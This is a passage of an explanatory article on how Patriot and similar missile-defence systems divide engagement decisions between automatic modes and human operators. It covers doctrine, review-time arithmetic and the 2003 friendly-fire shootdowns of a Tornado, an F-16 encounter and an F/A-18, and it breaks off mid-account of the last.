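# Automated and Semi-Automated Modes in Missile Interception Systems, and the Human Oversight of Them

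## From detection to intercept, and why machines do part of the work

A missile interception system detects an incoming weapon, works out where it is heading and fires an interceptor at it before it arrives. The interceptor is usually a guided missile, though some short-range systems fire a stream of shells instead. Armies place these systems around cities, bases and troops, and navies carry them on warships. Some incoming weapons are ballistic missiles, which burn their motors early in the flight and then follow an arc that a computer can predict. Others are cruise missiles, which fly under power like small aircraft, often just above the ground or the sea. Many of these systems also fire at drones and aircraft, and an aircraft may be friendly or carry civilians.

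Sensors, mostly radars, supply data to a battle management system, which consists of the computers and displays that combine the data, rank the threats and assign interceptors to them. An engagement is the assignment of an interceptor to one object and its firing. Launch control consists of the equipment and procedures used to fire the interceptor once an engagement is ordered.

Machines have done part of this work since the 1950s. Robert Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, traces the American effort in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic attack from the air. SAGE, a continental air defence network of the late 1950s, took in reports from radars around the edge of the United States, tracked the objects they reported and showed its operators which defences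 were in range, and the operators gave the order. Later SAGE could send updates to the firing units without a person relaying them. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which followed in the 1980s, can run the whole sequence automatically if their crews allow it.

### One interception, step by step

The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence (2020) divides the sequence into surveillance, detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapons assignment, engagement, and assessment. Other services use different words for much the same actions. A simple case is a coastal radar with a single object flying towards it.

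**Detection.** People choose where the radar stands and which sector it covers. The radar then sweeps that sector automatically and receives an echo.

**Tracking.** A track is the system's running record of one detected object, with its position, speed and assumed identity. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the doctrine that all the American services share, requires a machine process or a human operator to evaluate an echo before it becomes a track. (The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* mentions a newer edition, dated 6 April 2023.) In practice the machine joins successive echoes into a path and estimates speed and heading. An operator can notice errors the machine misses, such as two radars producing two tracks for one aircraft. The doctrine tells crews to take every opportunity that time allows to resolve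 such ambiguities before anyone fires.

Classification determines the type of object, such as a cruise missile or a helicopter. A related task, discrimination, separates real weapons from decoys. Identification determines whose object it is, and it causes most of the problems.

The best-known tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query and reply by which an aircraft shows that it is friendly. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder or the wrong code loaded. The U.S. Army still lists the lack of an appropriate code among the grounds on which a commander may declare an aircraft hostile, along with attacking or appearing to be about to attack. When crews cannot identify an aircraft by any positive method, they rely on procedure. They count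 it as friendly if it keeps to the agreed routes, heights and times, and may count it as hostile if it strays. They may also extend one aircraft's identity to others flying close to it, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as "guilt by association".

Some systems, including Patriot and Aegis, can assign identities automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say this reduces workload and speeds up identification in a crowded sky, but warn that it can lead to mistaken identity, friendly fire (firing on one's own or allied forces), attacks on civilians, or the protection of an enemy labelled as a friend. An operator can add outside information by matching the track to a pilot's voice report or asking a fighter crew to go and look. Ballistic missiles are easier to identify because their flight profile is so distinctive that the Army bases its rules for them on trajectory.

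During threat evaluation and weapons assignment, the computer predicts where and when the object will come down and what it threatens there. It then assigns a launcher that can reach the object. A person would make these calculations slowly. People contribute mostly beforehand, when commanders rank what the defence should protect, and during a long raid, when someone has to decide how many interceptors to keep in reserve.

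**Authorisation and launch.** Somebody, or some preset rule, permits the firing. Launch control then readies the interceptor and fires it.

Some interceptors, such as Patriot's, need guidance support from a ground radar in flight, while others, such as the shoulder-fired Stinger, home in on their own. A person can sometimes still intervene while the missile is in flight. In American usage, "hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and, if the equipment allows, to keep missiles already in flight from reaching the target. "Cease fire" stops further shots but lets missiles in the air continue, so confusing the two orders could kill a friendly pilot.

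**Assessment.** After an intercept attempt, sensors show whether the target is still coming. If it is, and time remains, the crew or the system fires again. This method, which soldiers call shoot-look-shoot, saves interceptors. When there is no time to look, the Army's manual provides for a salvo of two missiles launched almost together at one target.

In the Army, the people responsible for these steps work in a fire control element with five functions: overall fire control, surveillance, identification, weapons control, and network maintenance. One person may perform several of these functions when the pace permits.

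### What happens if the person does nothing

The names of operating modes vary by manufacturer and service, so it helps to sort the modes by what happens if the operator does nothing after a track appears.

In manual mode, the system only displays data, and people select the target and the weapon and order the launch. In semi-automatic mode, the machine recommends and prepares an engagement but does not launch until a person approves it. In automatic mode, the machine fires at any track that meets preset criteria unless a person stops it. Patriot offers both semi-automatic and automatic modes.

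*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, describes the same divide with two terms from automation research, management by consent and management by exception. The debate over autonomous weapons uses different terms, which SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) credits to Human Rights Watch. A person is "in the loop" if he or she must approve each engagement, as in manual and semi-automatic modes, and "on the loop" if he or she watches and can stop an engagement, as in automatic mode.

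People still shape what an automatic system does by choosing its criteria and switching the automatic mode on or off. CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* places humans in or on the loop even where a weapon detects, tracks and engages alone, because an operator can alter the governing rules or abort. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that once people have deployed such a weapon, it can apply force for a period without anyone's direct approval. It names Goalkeeper and Phalanx, two gun systems that shoot at incoming projectiles, as early examples. Both descriptions are accurate. How useful the power to abort is depends on how long that period is compared with the time a person needs to notice an error, and people are not good at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right.

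The test is also limited to the firing step. A system in semi-automatic mode can still identify objects automatically, in which case the operator approves an engagement based on a label that no human has checked. The operator is in the loop by any definition, but may have contributed very little to the decision.

### Who may give the order

The mode determines what the equipment will do, and a separate set of rules governs what the crew may do. Engagement authority is the right, held by a named commander or post, to order or permit firing at a track. In American practice it starts with the joint force commander, who normally delegates it to an area air defence commander, who may delegate it further.

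Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine separates the authority to fire from identification authority, which is the right to label a track, and from commit authority. Commit authority is the right to order preparations, such as sending a fighter towards an aircraft or telling a missile unit to track it. A commander can hold commit authority without the right to fire, and the doctrine suggests using this split to stop a lower-level command from accidentally escalating a conflict.

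The speed of the threat mostly determines how far down the chain of command the authority to fire goes. In the doctrine's example, a sector commander or higher decides whether to engage enemy aircraft, the missile units that would fire decide for ballistic missiles, and the lowest-level short-range units decide for cruise missiles and drones. The U.S. Army explains that its short-range crews cannot wait for a request to travel up the chain and back when the threat is a small drone or rocket.

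Weapons control status is a standing order on when crews may fire. Under *hold*, they may fire only in self-defence or on direct order. Under *tight*, which the Army calls the normal status, they may fire only at tracks identified as hostile. Under *free*, they may fire at any track not identified as friendly, including unknown ones. A commander can set one status for helicopters and another for missiles, or vary it by area.

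Status and mode need to agree, because a crew under weapons hold that left its system in automatic mode would be letting it fire at targets the crew itself is not permitted to engage. The Army also has an order called "engage hold", available on Patriot and on THAAD (a longer-range system against ballistic missiles), which blocks automatic engagement of one specified track while the system stays in automatic mode. It is mainly used to prevent a second, wasted engagement of a target already under fire.

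American doctrine also uses the terms centralised, decentralised and autonomous for "modes of control", which describe relations between people rather than how automated the weapon is. Under centralised control, the firing unit must ask a higher headquarters for permission before each engagement, so the headquarters is in the loop. Under decentralised control, the headquarters is on the loop, monitoring the unit and stepping in only when necessary. "Autonomous" here means only that the unit has lost all contact with its headquarters and its commander carries on alone under the existing rules.

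### The seconds available

A missile flying low over the sea gives the clearest case for automation, because the curve of the Earth hides it until late. The technical reference site RF Essentials gives the standard formula for the radar horizon, which allows for the slight bending of radar beams by the atmosphere. With heights in metres and the answer in kilometres, it reduces to

$$R \approx 4.12\,(\sqrt{h_{\text{antenna}}} + \sqrt{h_{\text{target}}})$$

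A radar with its antenna 15 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water at a range of about 25 km. In this example, the intercept must happen at least 5 km from the ship, the machine needs 8 seconds to form a track and assign a weapon, and the interceptor flies for 6 seconds. These values are illustrative and don't describe any real ship. The table shows the results for a missile just below the speed of sound and for one at well over twice that speed.

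| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from horizon to 5 km | 67 s | 22 s |
| Tracking and weapon assignment | −8 s | −8 s |
| Interceptor flight | −6 s | −6 s |
| **Left for a person** | **53 s** | **8 s** |

In 53 seconds a person can look at a track, query it and ask a colleague, but eight seconds allows little more than pressing a button they already expected to press. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the person's time by more than a factor of six because the machine still takes 14 seconds. A taller mast helps somewhat. The 30-metre antenna in RF Essentials' worked example moves the horizon out to 31.8 km, which on the same assumptions adds about seven seconds against the fast missile.

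The crew has less time if it wants a second try. The second interceptor must still meet the missile by 5 km, so the first has to meet it further out, which means launching earlier. If both interceptors fly at the same average speed and nobody spends any time checking for a miss, the crew has about 45 seconds to act against the slow missile. Against the fast one, the available time is about four seconds too short even with no human delay. The defender's only choice then is to fire a salvo at the outset, which uses more interceptors.

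The number of incoming missiles matters as well as their speed. A crew that needs ten seconds per track could deal with five slow missiles arriving together, but a sixth would get through unexamined. According to Work, the automatic mode in air defence systems is meant for raids so large that they would overwhelm human operators.

Short-range ballistic missiles seem to leave more time. Bertuccelli puts the flight of Iraq's Al Hussein missile at six to seven minutes and that of the shorter-ranged Al Samoud at three to four. He also estimates the steps of a Patriot engagement: about 20 seconds to detect the launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify the launch, the expected impact point and the identity, and another 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor. The total, 50 to 100 seconds, is less than even the shortest of those flights. These figures are rough,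 but even the ten-second minimum for verification is longer than the time the fast sea-skimmer leaves.

A crew can use the full flight time, though, only if warning reaches it soon after the launch, and radars for ballistic missile defence depend on satellites to direct their search. The incoming missile must also come within the interceptor's reach. Experience at sea suggests that the remaining time can be very short. During its deployment of 2023 and 2024, the American destroyer *Carney* faced anti-ship ballistic missiles that the Houthi movement fired from Yemen. Its commander, Jeremy Robertson, put the whole process at "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" in Navy Times' *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*. In that time, according to Task & Purpose, the crew had to detect the missile, establish whether it was inbound and decide how to engage it. Robertson's range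 starts just above the eight seconds calculated above and lies far below Bertuccelli's minutes, so a crew cannot reliably infer how long it will have from the fact that a missile is ballistic.

### Two ways to be wrong

A defence can fail to fire at a real missile, or it can fire at something else. Better sensors can reduce both errors. With the same sensors, a commander who requires less evidence to call a track hostile will let fewer missiles through but shoot at more innocent objects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that if many aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction, a commander may have to rely on weaker identification and accept a higher risk of friendly fire so that no "leaker" reaches its target.

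The choice of mode determines which error follows when the operator is late, distracted or overloaded. In semi-automatic mode, a real missile gets through because the operator did not answer the system's recommendation, while in automatic mode the system fires an interceptor at the wrong target because the operator did not notice its mistake.

In Bertuccelli's crude comparison, failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. On those numbers, a crew should strongly favour firing, and he suggests that this may help explain why Patriot crews kept using automatic mode despite known problems with false targets. But the second figure holds only for military aircraft with small crews. *Meaning-less Human Control* examines three airliners that air defences shot down, in 1988, 2014 and 2020. The first, Iran Air Flight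 655, had 290 people on board. The comparison also leaves out how often each situation arises. In a tense week with no attack under way, nearly every track over a busy air route is innocent, so a crew that followed a rule suited to a raid would mostly fire at the wrong targets.

Human decisions can also be wrong. Work attributes the loss of Flight 655 to overload among the crew of the American cruiser that fired, and thinks that more automation in combining the data might have prevented it. That is conjecture about one case, but it is a fair reason not to assume that the slower mode is the safe one. Work also stresses that Patriot and Aegis can revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

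The U.S. Army lets commanders set different levels of control for ballistic missiles, drones, aeroplanes and helicopters, so a missile unit might decide for itself whether to engage ballistic missiles but need permission to engage aircraft. This arrangement depends on correct classification. If the system classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile, the crew will handle it under the missile rules, which set a shorter deadline and a lower standard of proof.

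## Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes

The U.S. Army brought Patriot into service in January 1984 to shoot down aircraft, and from 1988 upgraded it to engage short-range ballistic missiles as well. Its two modes are unusually easy to trace because *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), an Army manual later cleared for public release, describes each of the crew's switches and displays. The software has changed several times since, so exact settings will differ today, but the basic division between the modes remains.

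### The battery and its crew

A Patriot battery has one radar, one control station and up to eight launchers, plus a generator truck and radio masts. The radar faces in a fixed direction and steers its beam electronically, and it does everything from searching for targets to guiding the interceptors. The launchers stand between 120 metres and a kilometre from the radar. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a later Army manual, each launcher carries either four of the older missiles, which explode near the target, or sixteen of the newer PAC-3 missiles, which hit it directly.

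During an air battle, the only people at work are in the control station, a shelter on the back of a truck. The tactical control officer and the tactical control assistant, who is an enlisted soldier, sit at display consoles, and a third person operates the radios. The Army splits the console work so that one operator starts and monitors engagements while the other makes sure nobody fires at a friendly aircraft. In Bertuccelli's description, the officer identifies the track and decides whether to engage, and the assistant fires.

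Up to six batteries report to a battalion post, where a tactical director and an assistant sit at a similar pair of consoles. The post has no radar of its own. It merges the batteries' tracks, resolves conflicts when two batteries label the same aircraft differently, and can order a battery to fire. In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017) writes that an Air Force authority above the battalion gives permission to engage. Hawley worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, much of that time for the Army's research laboratory, and his account for the Center for a New American Security is the main critical history of the automatic mode.

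### How a track reaches the firing queue

Both modes begin with the same computer processing, which first requires an identity for each track. Crews can turn on automatic identification in either mode. The computer then adds points when a track meets a friendly criterion, such as keeping to a safe-passage corridor, and subtracts points for hostile signs, such as entering a prohibited area or jamming the radar. The total, which the computer recalculates every few seconds, determines the track's label. Crews cannot change the point values, but they choose among three sets, for peacetime, rising tension and war, so the same flight path could get a different label under a different set.

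The next setting is the weapons control status, which the crew selects with a switch on the console. The computer applies this status to its automatic fire, and under *hold* it engages nothing by itself. If a hold order arrives by voice and the crew doesn't set the switch to match, the computer could still launch automatically. Commanders can also give a block of airspace its own status, such as a hold around an area where friendly aircraft refuel.

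The computer then works out which defended place each remaining track threatens, and how long the battery can wait:

$$t_{\text{last launch}} = t_{\text{target arrives}} - t_{\text{interceptor flight}}$$

If an aircraft is 90 seconds from an airfield and an interceptor needs 40 seconds to reach the edge of the defended area, the battery has 50 seconds left to launch. (The numbers are illustrative.) The computer queues threatening tracks mainly by the importance of what they threaten, and moves a track up if the battery has less than ten seconds left to launch against it. It re-sorts the queue every second, but the operator's list keeps its old order until he presses the display button again. A blinking track number is the only sign that his list is out of date.

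### An engagement in semi-automatic mode

The assistant has a map display and can call up a table that shows queued tracks on the left and tracks already under fire on the right. Two countdowns matter for each queued track. One reaches zero when an interceptor would first have a good chance of a kill, and the other when the last chance to launch passes. The crew has the time between the two to decide, which may be minutes for a distant aircraft and almost nothing for a track the radar picks up late.

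The assistant fires by selecting the track and pressing the engage button. If the order comes from the battalion, an alert appears on his console, but he still has to press the button. If he does nothing, the second countdown passes zero and the track drops to the bottom of its priority group, because an interceptor could no longer arrive in time.

Several interlocks can prevent a launch after an operator presses the button. The computer rejects the command if no launcher is available, or if the track's identity or the weapons control status does not permit firing. To fire at a track labelled friendly, an operator must first relabel it hostile. The computer also sends a final IFF query just before launch. A valid reply on the military's secure code cancels the engagement and changes the label to friend, while a valid reply on one of the less secure codes puts a hold on the track. If the IFF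 equipment is out of order, the system skips this check and proceeds with the launch.

The launcher then receives its data, runs an automatic countdown and fires. The display can show the predicted meeting point with a countdown beside it, and the operator can still abort the missile until that countdown ends, as Hawley confirms. The 1987 manual also describes a much cruder method of aborting, which is to switch off the radar's transmissions. This destroys every interceptor the battery has in the air, but the battery also loses all its tracks. The manual predates the PAC-3 missile, which uses its own seeker on the final approach, so the method may not work the same way for that missile.

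### The same engagement in automatic mode

Automatic mode works the same way as semi-automatic mode until the track is in the queue. The computer then issues the engagement order itself, and the first countdown shows the time until the system fires.

A setting that the U.S. Army called operator override time, adjustable from 0 to 30 seconds, is meant to give the crew time to object to an engagement. A track must stay in the queue for at least that long before the system may engage it, so a setting of zero does not guarantee any time for review. A dash beside the countdown means that the system is ready to engage and is waiting only to give the operator time to object. Bertuccelli roughly estimated that verifying a track by hand took 10 to 60 seconds, so even the longest setting might be too short for a difficult case, although an operator can start checking before the track joins the queue.

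An operator can stop the shot by relabeling the track, putting a hold on it, changing the weapons control status or switching the system back to semi-automatic. After launch, he can abort. He can also fire at a track manually without leaving automatic mode. The Army's later manual, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), keeps the principle that the operator "can override any automatic engagement decision".

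Apart from operator consent, the two modes differ in smaller ways. If hills are likely to hide the target from the radar before the interceptor arrives, the computer marks the track with an M but does not delay an automatic shot. The Army advised operators to use their judgement and wait. In automatic mode, the computer applies preset limits on using interceptors against low-priority targets, while in semi-automatic mode the battalion operator has to remember those limits. If the computer cannot confirm a kill within a set time, it records a miss and evaluates the target for engagement again, which in automatic mode can lead to a second launch without an operator requesting it.

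### Standby and ready

The launchers have their own controls, separate from the semi-automatic and automatic modes. After setting up a launcher, the crew turns a key-type switch from local to remote and then has one minute to get at least 90 metres away. The control station operates the launcher from then on.

A launcher under remote control can be in standby or ready. The control station cannot fire from a launcher in standby, so a commander can leave the computer in automatic mode and still prevent it from launching missiles. Army commanders adopted this arrangement in 2003, after a Patriot battery shot down a British aircraft. Hawley thinks they wanted a second look before the system could engage.

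| | All launchers in standby | At least one launcher ready |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Semi-automatic mode** | Cannot fire | Fires at a track once an operator approves |
| **Automatic mode** | Cannot fire, but will engage an eligible track once a launcher is ready | Fires at an eligible track unless someone stops it |

The weakness of the arrangement is that an order to bring the launchers to ready has different effects in the two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it only prepares them, because somebody must still approve the shot. In automatic mode, it amounts to an order to fire if an eligible track is in the queue. Whoever gives the order therefore has to know the mode of every battery that will receive it. In the second mistaken engagement of 2003, the tactical director either did not know the mode or forgot it.

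The override time may give less protection here than it seems to. Under the rule in the 1987 manual, the clock measures how long a track has been in the queue. A track that has waited there for a minute while the launchers were on standby would already have used up its 30 seconds, so the system could fire as soon as a launcher became ready. This is an inference from the manual, and the 2003 software may have worked differently, but it fits Hawley's account, in which the first available launcher fires automatically.

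### Why ballistic missiles got the automatic mode

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for defending against long-range nuclear missiles. In Safeguard, people gave a go-ahead and the computer then controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for Safeguard, which would have been firing at the edge of space in a nuclear war. Patriot covers lower and far more crowded airspace, where mistakes in classifying and identifying tracks are much more likely. This account comes from one conversation, but it would explain why the automatic mode was, in Hawley's view, such a jump from the semi-automatic mode, which was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the Army's previous system.

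Before Patriot entered service, Hawley took part in studies that suggested the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. Its rules were "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. He recalls that units were initially instructed not to use the mode, and that the Army changed its mind because of the 1991 Gulf War.

The Army's manual of February 1987, from four years before that war, is hard to reconcile with this. It calls automatic the preferred engagement mode because of "the anticipated intensity of future conflicts". The threat it describes is a large force of aircraft, the kind of target for which Hawley's studies had advised against automation.

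The two accounts can be partly reconciled. Hawley says that some people in the Army favoured the automatic mode from the start, and the 1987 manual replaced an edition of June 1984, so the official preference may have changed between the two editions. The manual also left the choice of mode to each unit's standing procedures, which could have been more cautious than the doctrine. But the Army must have come to favour automatic operation before 1991. Crews first relied on it in combat that year, and the war changed the kind of target they needed it for.

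That target was the Scud, a ballistic missile that Iraq fired at Saudi Arabia and Israel. According to Hawley, a ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step, and semi-automatic mode did not give crews enough help. The usual objection to automatic fire, that it may hit a friendly aircraft, is also weaker against Scuds because aircraft don't follow a ballistic missile's trajectory. The case for human control is stronger with aircraft, because a crew generally has longer to decide and the track may well be friendly. Hawley describes batteries in 2003 as being in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which implies a separate setting for that class of target, whereas the 1987 manual has a single engagement mode for all targets.

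The division still depends on correct classification, and there were signs of classification problems in the 1991 Gulf War. Bertuccelli mentions false targets on Patriot displays during the war, and Hawley reports anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, again because of classification and identification errors in automatic mode.

The Army nevertheless came out of the war with great confidence in Patriot and, Hawley argues, with unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. Critics disputed from the beginning whether the record justified that confidence. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who studied video of the engagements, put the interception rate at "possibly even 0%", in a remark quoted by Bertuccelli. If he was right, crews learned to trust the automatic mode because of interceptions that had not happened. The Army still turned its planning towards ballistic missiles. By 1997 it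 described them as perhaps the most alarming air threat outside Europe and the former Soviet Union, and listed fifteen countries that had deployed them.

### Is the automatic mode "all-or-none"?

Hawley's main criticism is that the automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which operators can influence the engagement logic while it is running. The 1987 manual, taken literally, contradicts him. A crew in automatic mode could relabel tracks, hold fire on one of them, forbid automatic fire in one block of airspace, change the range at which the battery engages, and change the review time. A battalion operator could also select a single target and have the computer order the shot once the chances of a kill were good, a middle course between approving every launch and approving none.

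His criticism is stronger when applied to the time available in a fight. Most of these controls work best in advance, since crews enter the defended places, airspace boundaries and identification criteria during setup. Nearly all the controls that remain useful in the last seconds are ways to stop or prevent an engagement, and an operator has to spot the error before using them. If nine tracks joined the queue together with the review time at its maximum, the operator would have a little over three seconds for each. The queue doesn't show which of the nine most needs review, because it ranks tracks by the danger they pose, and a misidentified airliner could be anywhere in it. The 1987 manual describes no setting under which the system would fire at clear cases and refer doubtful ones to a person.

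So "all-or-none" is too strong a description of the equipment, but a fair one of what a hurried operator is likely to experience. A longer review time would also leave less time before the last possible launch, and in a dense raid some targets would get through while the system waited for objections that operators did not make.

Like Work, Hawley supports a high level of automation against very large raids. He warns that operators who trust the machine too little can also cause a failure, by not letting it operate as automatically as the situation requires. He objects to using automatic mode by default, with crews whose training did not prepare them to doubt it.

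### Ukraine, the Gulf and the Army's newer command system

Patriot crews have since fought in Ukraine and in the Gulf, against ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones. There appears to be no public record of which modes they used in 2025 and 2026, how long they set the review time, or whether they kept their launchers in standby between attacks. An interception looks the same from outside in either mode, so videos and official tallies of missiles shot down cannot show which one a crew used. Hawley's reasoning suggests that crews would use automatic mode against ballistic missiles and require a person's approval for anything that might be an aircraft. That is a guess based on the time pressure, and a crew short of interceptors would have a reason to approve even ballistic missile shots one by one.

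The U.S. Army is replacing Patriot's control station and battalion post with the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which connects radars and launchers of different types over one network. A crew using it can engage a track that its own radar has not detected. Sharing data should help with identification, because a false track on one radar may not appear on another that covers the same airspace. But it does not determine who approves the shot. Answering that for IBCS would require knowing whether it has separate automatic settings for missiles and aircraft, how long an operator has to object, and what happens to a waiting track when a launcher comes to ready, and these details do not appear to be public.

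Hawley's 2017 report gives one reason for caution about any replacement for Patriot. He wrote that Patriot's developers had fixed the requirements early and put off most of the serious testing with operators until the design was nearly finished, when little could change. He saw the same pattern in the programmes for Patriot's successors, which he did not name.

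## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the changes that followed

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, the Patriot crews' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that gives the US secretary of defense independent advice. But they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. Over eleven days, American batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen, and locked a radar on to a third, whose pilot fired on the battery. In both shootdowns, the system had labelled a track as a missile, and the crews treated it as one.

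The full inquiry reports are secret, and the published summaries leave out some basic facts.

| | Tornado, 22 March | F-16, 24 March | F/A-18, 2 April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Label on the track** | Anti-radiation missile | Hostile aircraft, according to press reports | Ballistic missile |
| **Mode** | Not published | Automatic, according to press reports | Automatic for ballistic missiles |
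| **Launchers** | Not published, probably ready | Not published | Standby, then ready |
| **IFF result** | No reply | Not published | Not published |
| **Who could have stopped it** | Battery crew | Possibly nobody at the battery | Battalion's tactical director, battery crew |
| **Time to decide** | About a minute, or under ten seconds | Not published | Not published, probably seconds |

### The Tornado

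ZG710 was the second of two Royal Air Force Tornados returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London, the date the inquiries use), killing both men on board. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry.

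*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) describes the shootdown of the Tornado ZG710 from both the ground and the air. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. Patriot's computer compares a track's flight profile with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles, and ZG710 met those criteria as it started to descend, so the computer misclassified it. The crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An IFF query brought no reply, and they launched. Just before the descent, the Tornado's crew had checked their IFF switches and found them correctly set.

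The switches were set correctly, but the transponder was faulty. The RAF board thought its power supply had probably failed, and some failures of that kind gave no warning in the cockpit. The board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any query during the mission. Early accounts had blamed the dead crew. In the investigation *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had travelled with a Patriot unit, recalls that the first report to reach the unit blamed the Tornado's crew. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated a report that the aircraft had missed the zone cleared for friendly traffic. The board found that the aircraft had followed the published speeds and heights, and blamed the planners for writing those procedures without taking the Patriot batteries' positions into account.

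The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could contact their battalion only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had little information about the wider air picture. The battery could send the encrypted IFF query, known as Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. This is a little hard to reconcile with its explanation of the fault, since a transponder without power might not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

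The Ministry of Defence describes the battery as operating "autonomously", which can mislead because the word refers to the battery's weak connection to headquarters, not to its firing mode. Government Executive may have misread the word in the same way in its account of an Army lessons-learned briefing from 2003. The magazine took the sentence "Every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units" as advice against automatic mode, but it could equally be advice to keep batteries connected.

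The battery's mode at the time is not public. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a person pressed the button, but the Defense Science Board called the operating protocol of the whole campaign "largely automatic". The launchers were presumably ready, because commanders adopted the standby arrangement only after this incident.

The sources also disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence puts it at about one minute. Hawley (2007) puts it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report on how well the Army had fitted the system to its users. The two figures may start from different points, perhaps the first appearance of the track and the last check before firing, but neither source explains what it measured.

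The board believed that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would probably have dropped the missile label as ZG710's flight path changed. Advice to wait already existed for aircraft. UPI (2003) describes a simulation, presented in 1995, in which friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for between 30 and 79 seconds, while hostile ones did so for at least 90. Patriot crews who waited 60 seconds before firing would have cut friendly fire by 86% without letting more enemies through. But that rule was meant for targets believed to be aircraft. A crew that believes an anti-radiation missile is a minute away cannot wait that long, so the false label also prevented the delay that was the best way to correct it.

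*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules without negligence. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules among eight contributory factors. Caplin (2004), a defence minister, told Parliament that the rules were "not sufficiently robust" to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. The British finding is more useful for preventing another accident, because transponders fail and air defences have to allow for that.

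### The F-16

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 flying about 30 miles south of Najaf, in Iraq. The pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile and damaged the battery's radar, as Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported from a Central Command briefing. Nobody was hurt. The AGM-88 was the first real anti-radiation missile in these events. The Defense Science Board wrote that the pilot's target was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

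UPI, citing a newspaper report, wrote that the crew had taken cover from artillery fire and left the system in automatic mode. Government Executive gave the same account and added that the radar had wrongly identified the F-16 as an enemy. If this is right, no one was at the battery's console to intervene. The battalion might still have been able to, but no public evidence shows whether anyone there was watching.

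It is also unclear whether the battery was about to fire. If the standby order that followed the Tornado's loss had reached this battery within a day, the battery could have tracked the F-16 but not launched at it. The pilot could not have known that. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* quotes Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of weapons testing, who thought the pilot had done the right thing.

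Other pilots had similar scares. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air campaign, in which pilots whose aircraft had been locked onto by Patriot radars released decoys, manoeuvred hard and radioed the airborne control aircraft to have the lock broken.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, a British commander said publicly that the Americans had reviewed Patriot's rules and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement", according to UPI. Commanders had also put launchers in standby as a safeguard. Ten days later, Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old US Navy pilot.

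Just after midnight on 2 April, White and another F/A-18 pilot were returning to their aircraft carrier from a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary of what happened on the ground. A Patriot battery identified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command post, which also designated the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit the battery was defending. As each report made the others more convincing, operators at all three places became "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same hostile missile.

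The command post then gave the order that led to the launch. According to Central Command's summary, the order was to fire two missiles. Hawley, who assessed the shootdowns for the Army, quotes the order as "Bring your launchers to ready" and says the tactical director, the officer in charge at the post, meant only to prepare the launchers. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Riggs, relying mostly on unnamed Army sources, also describes an order to bring the launchers up, which set off an automated launch of two missiles. Central Command may have described the order's effect rather than its wording.

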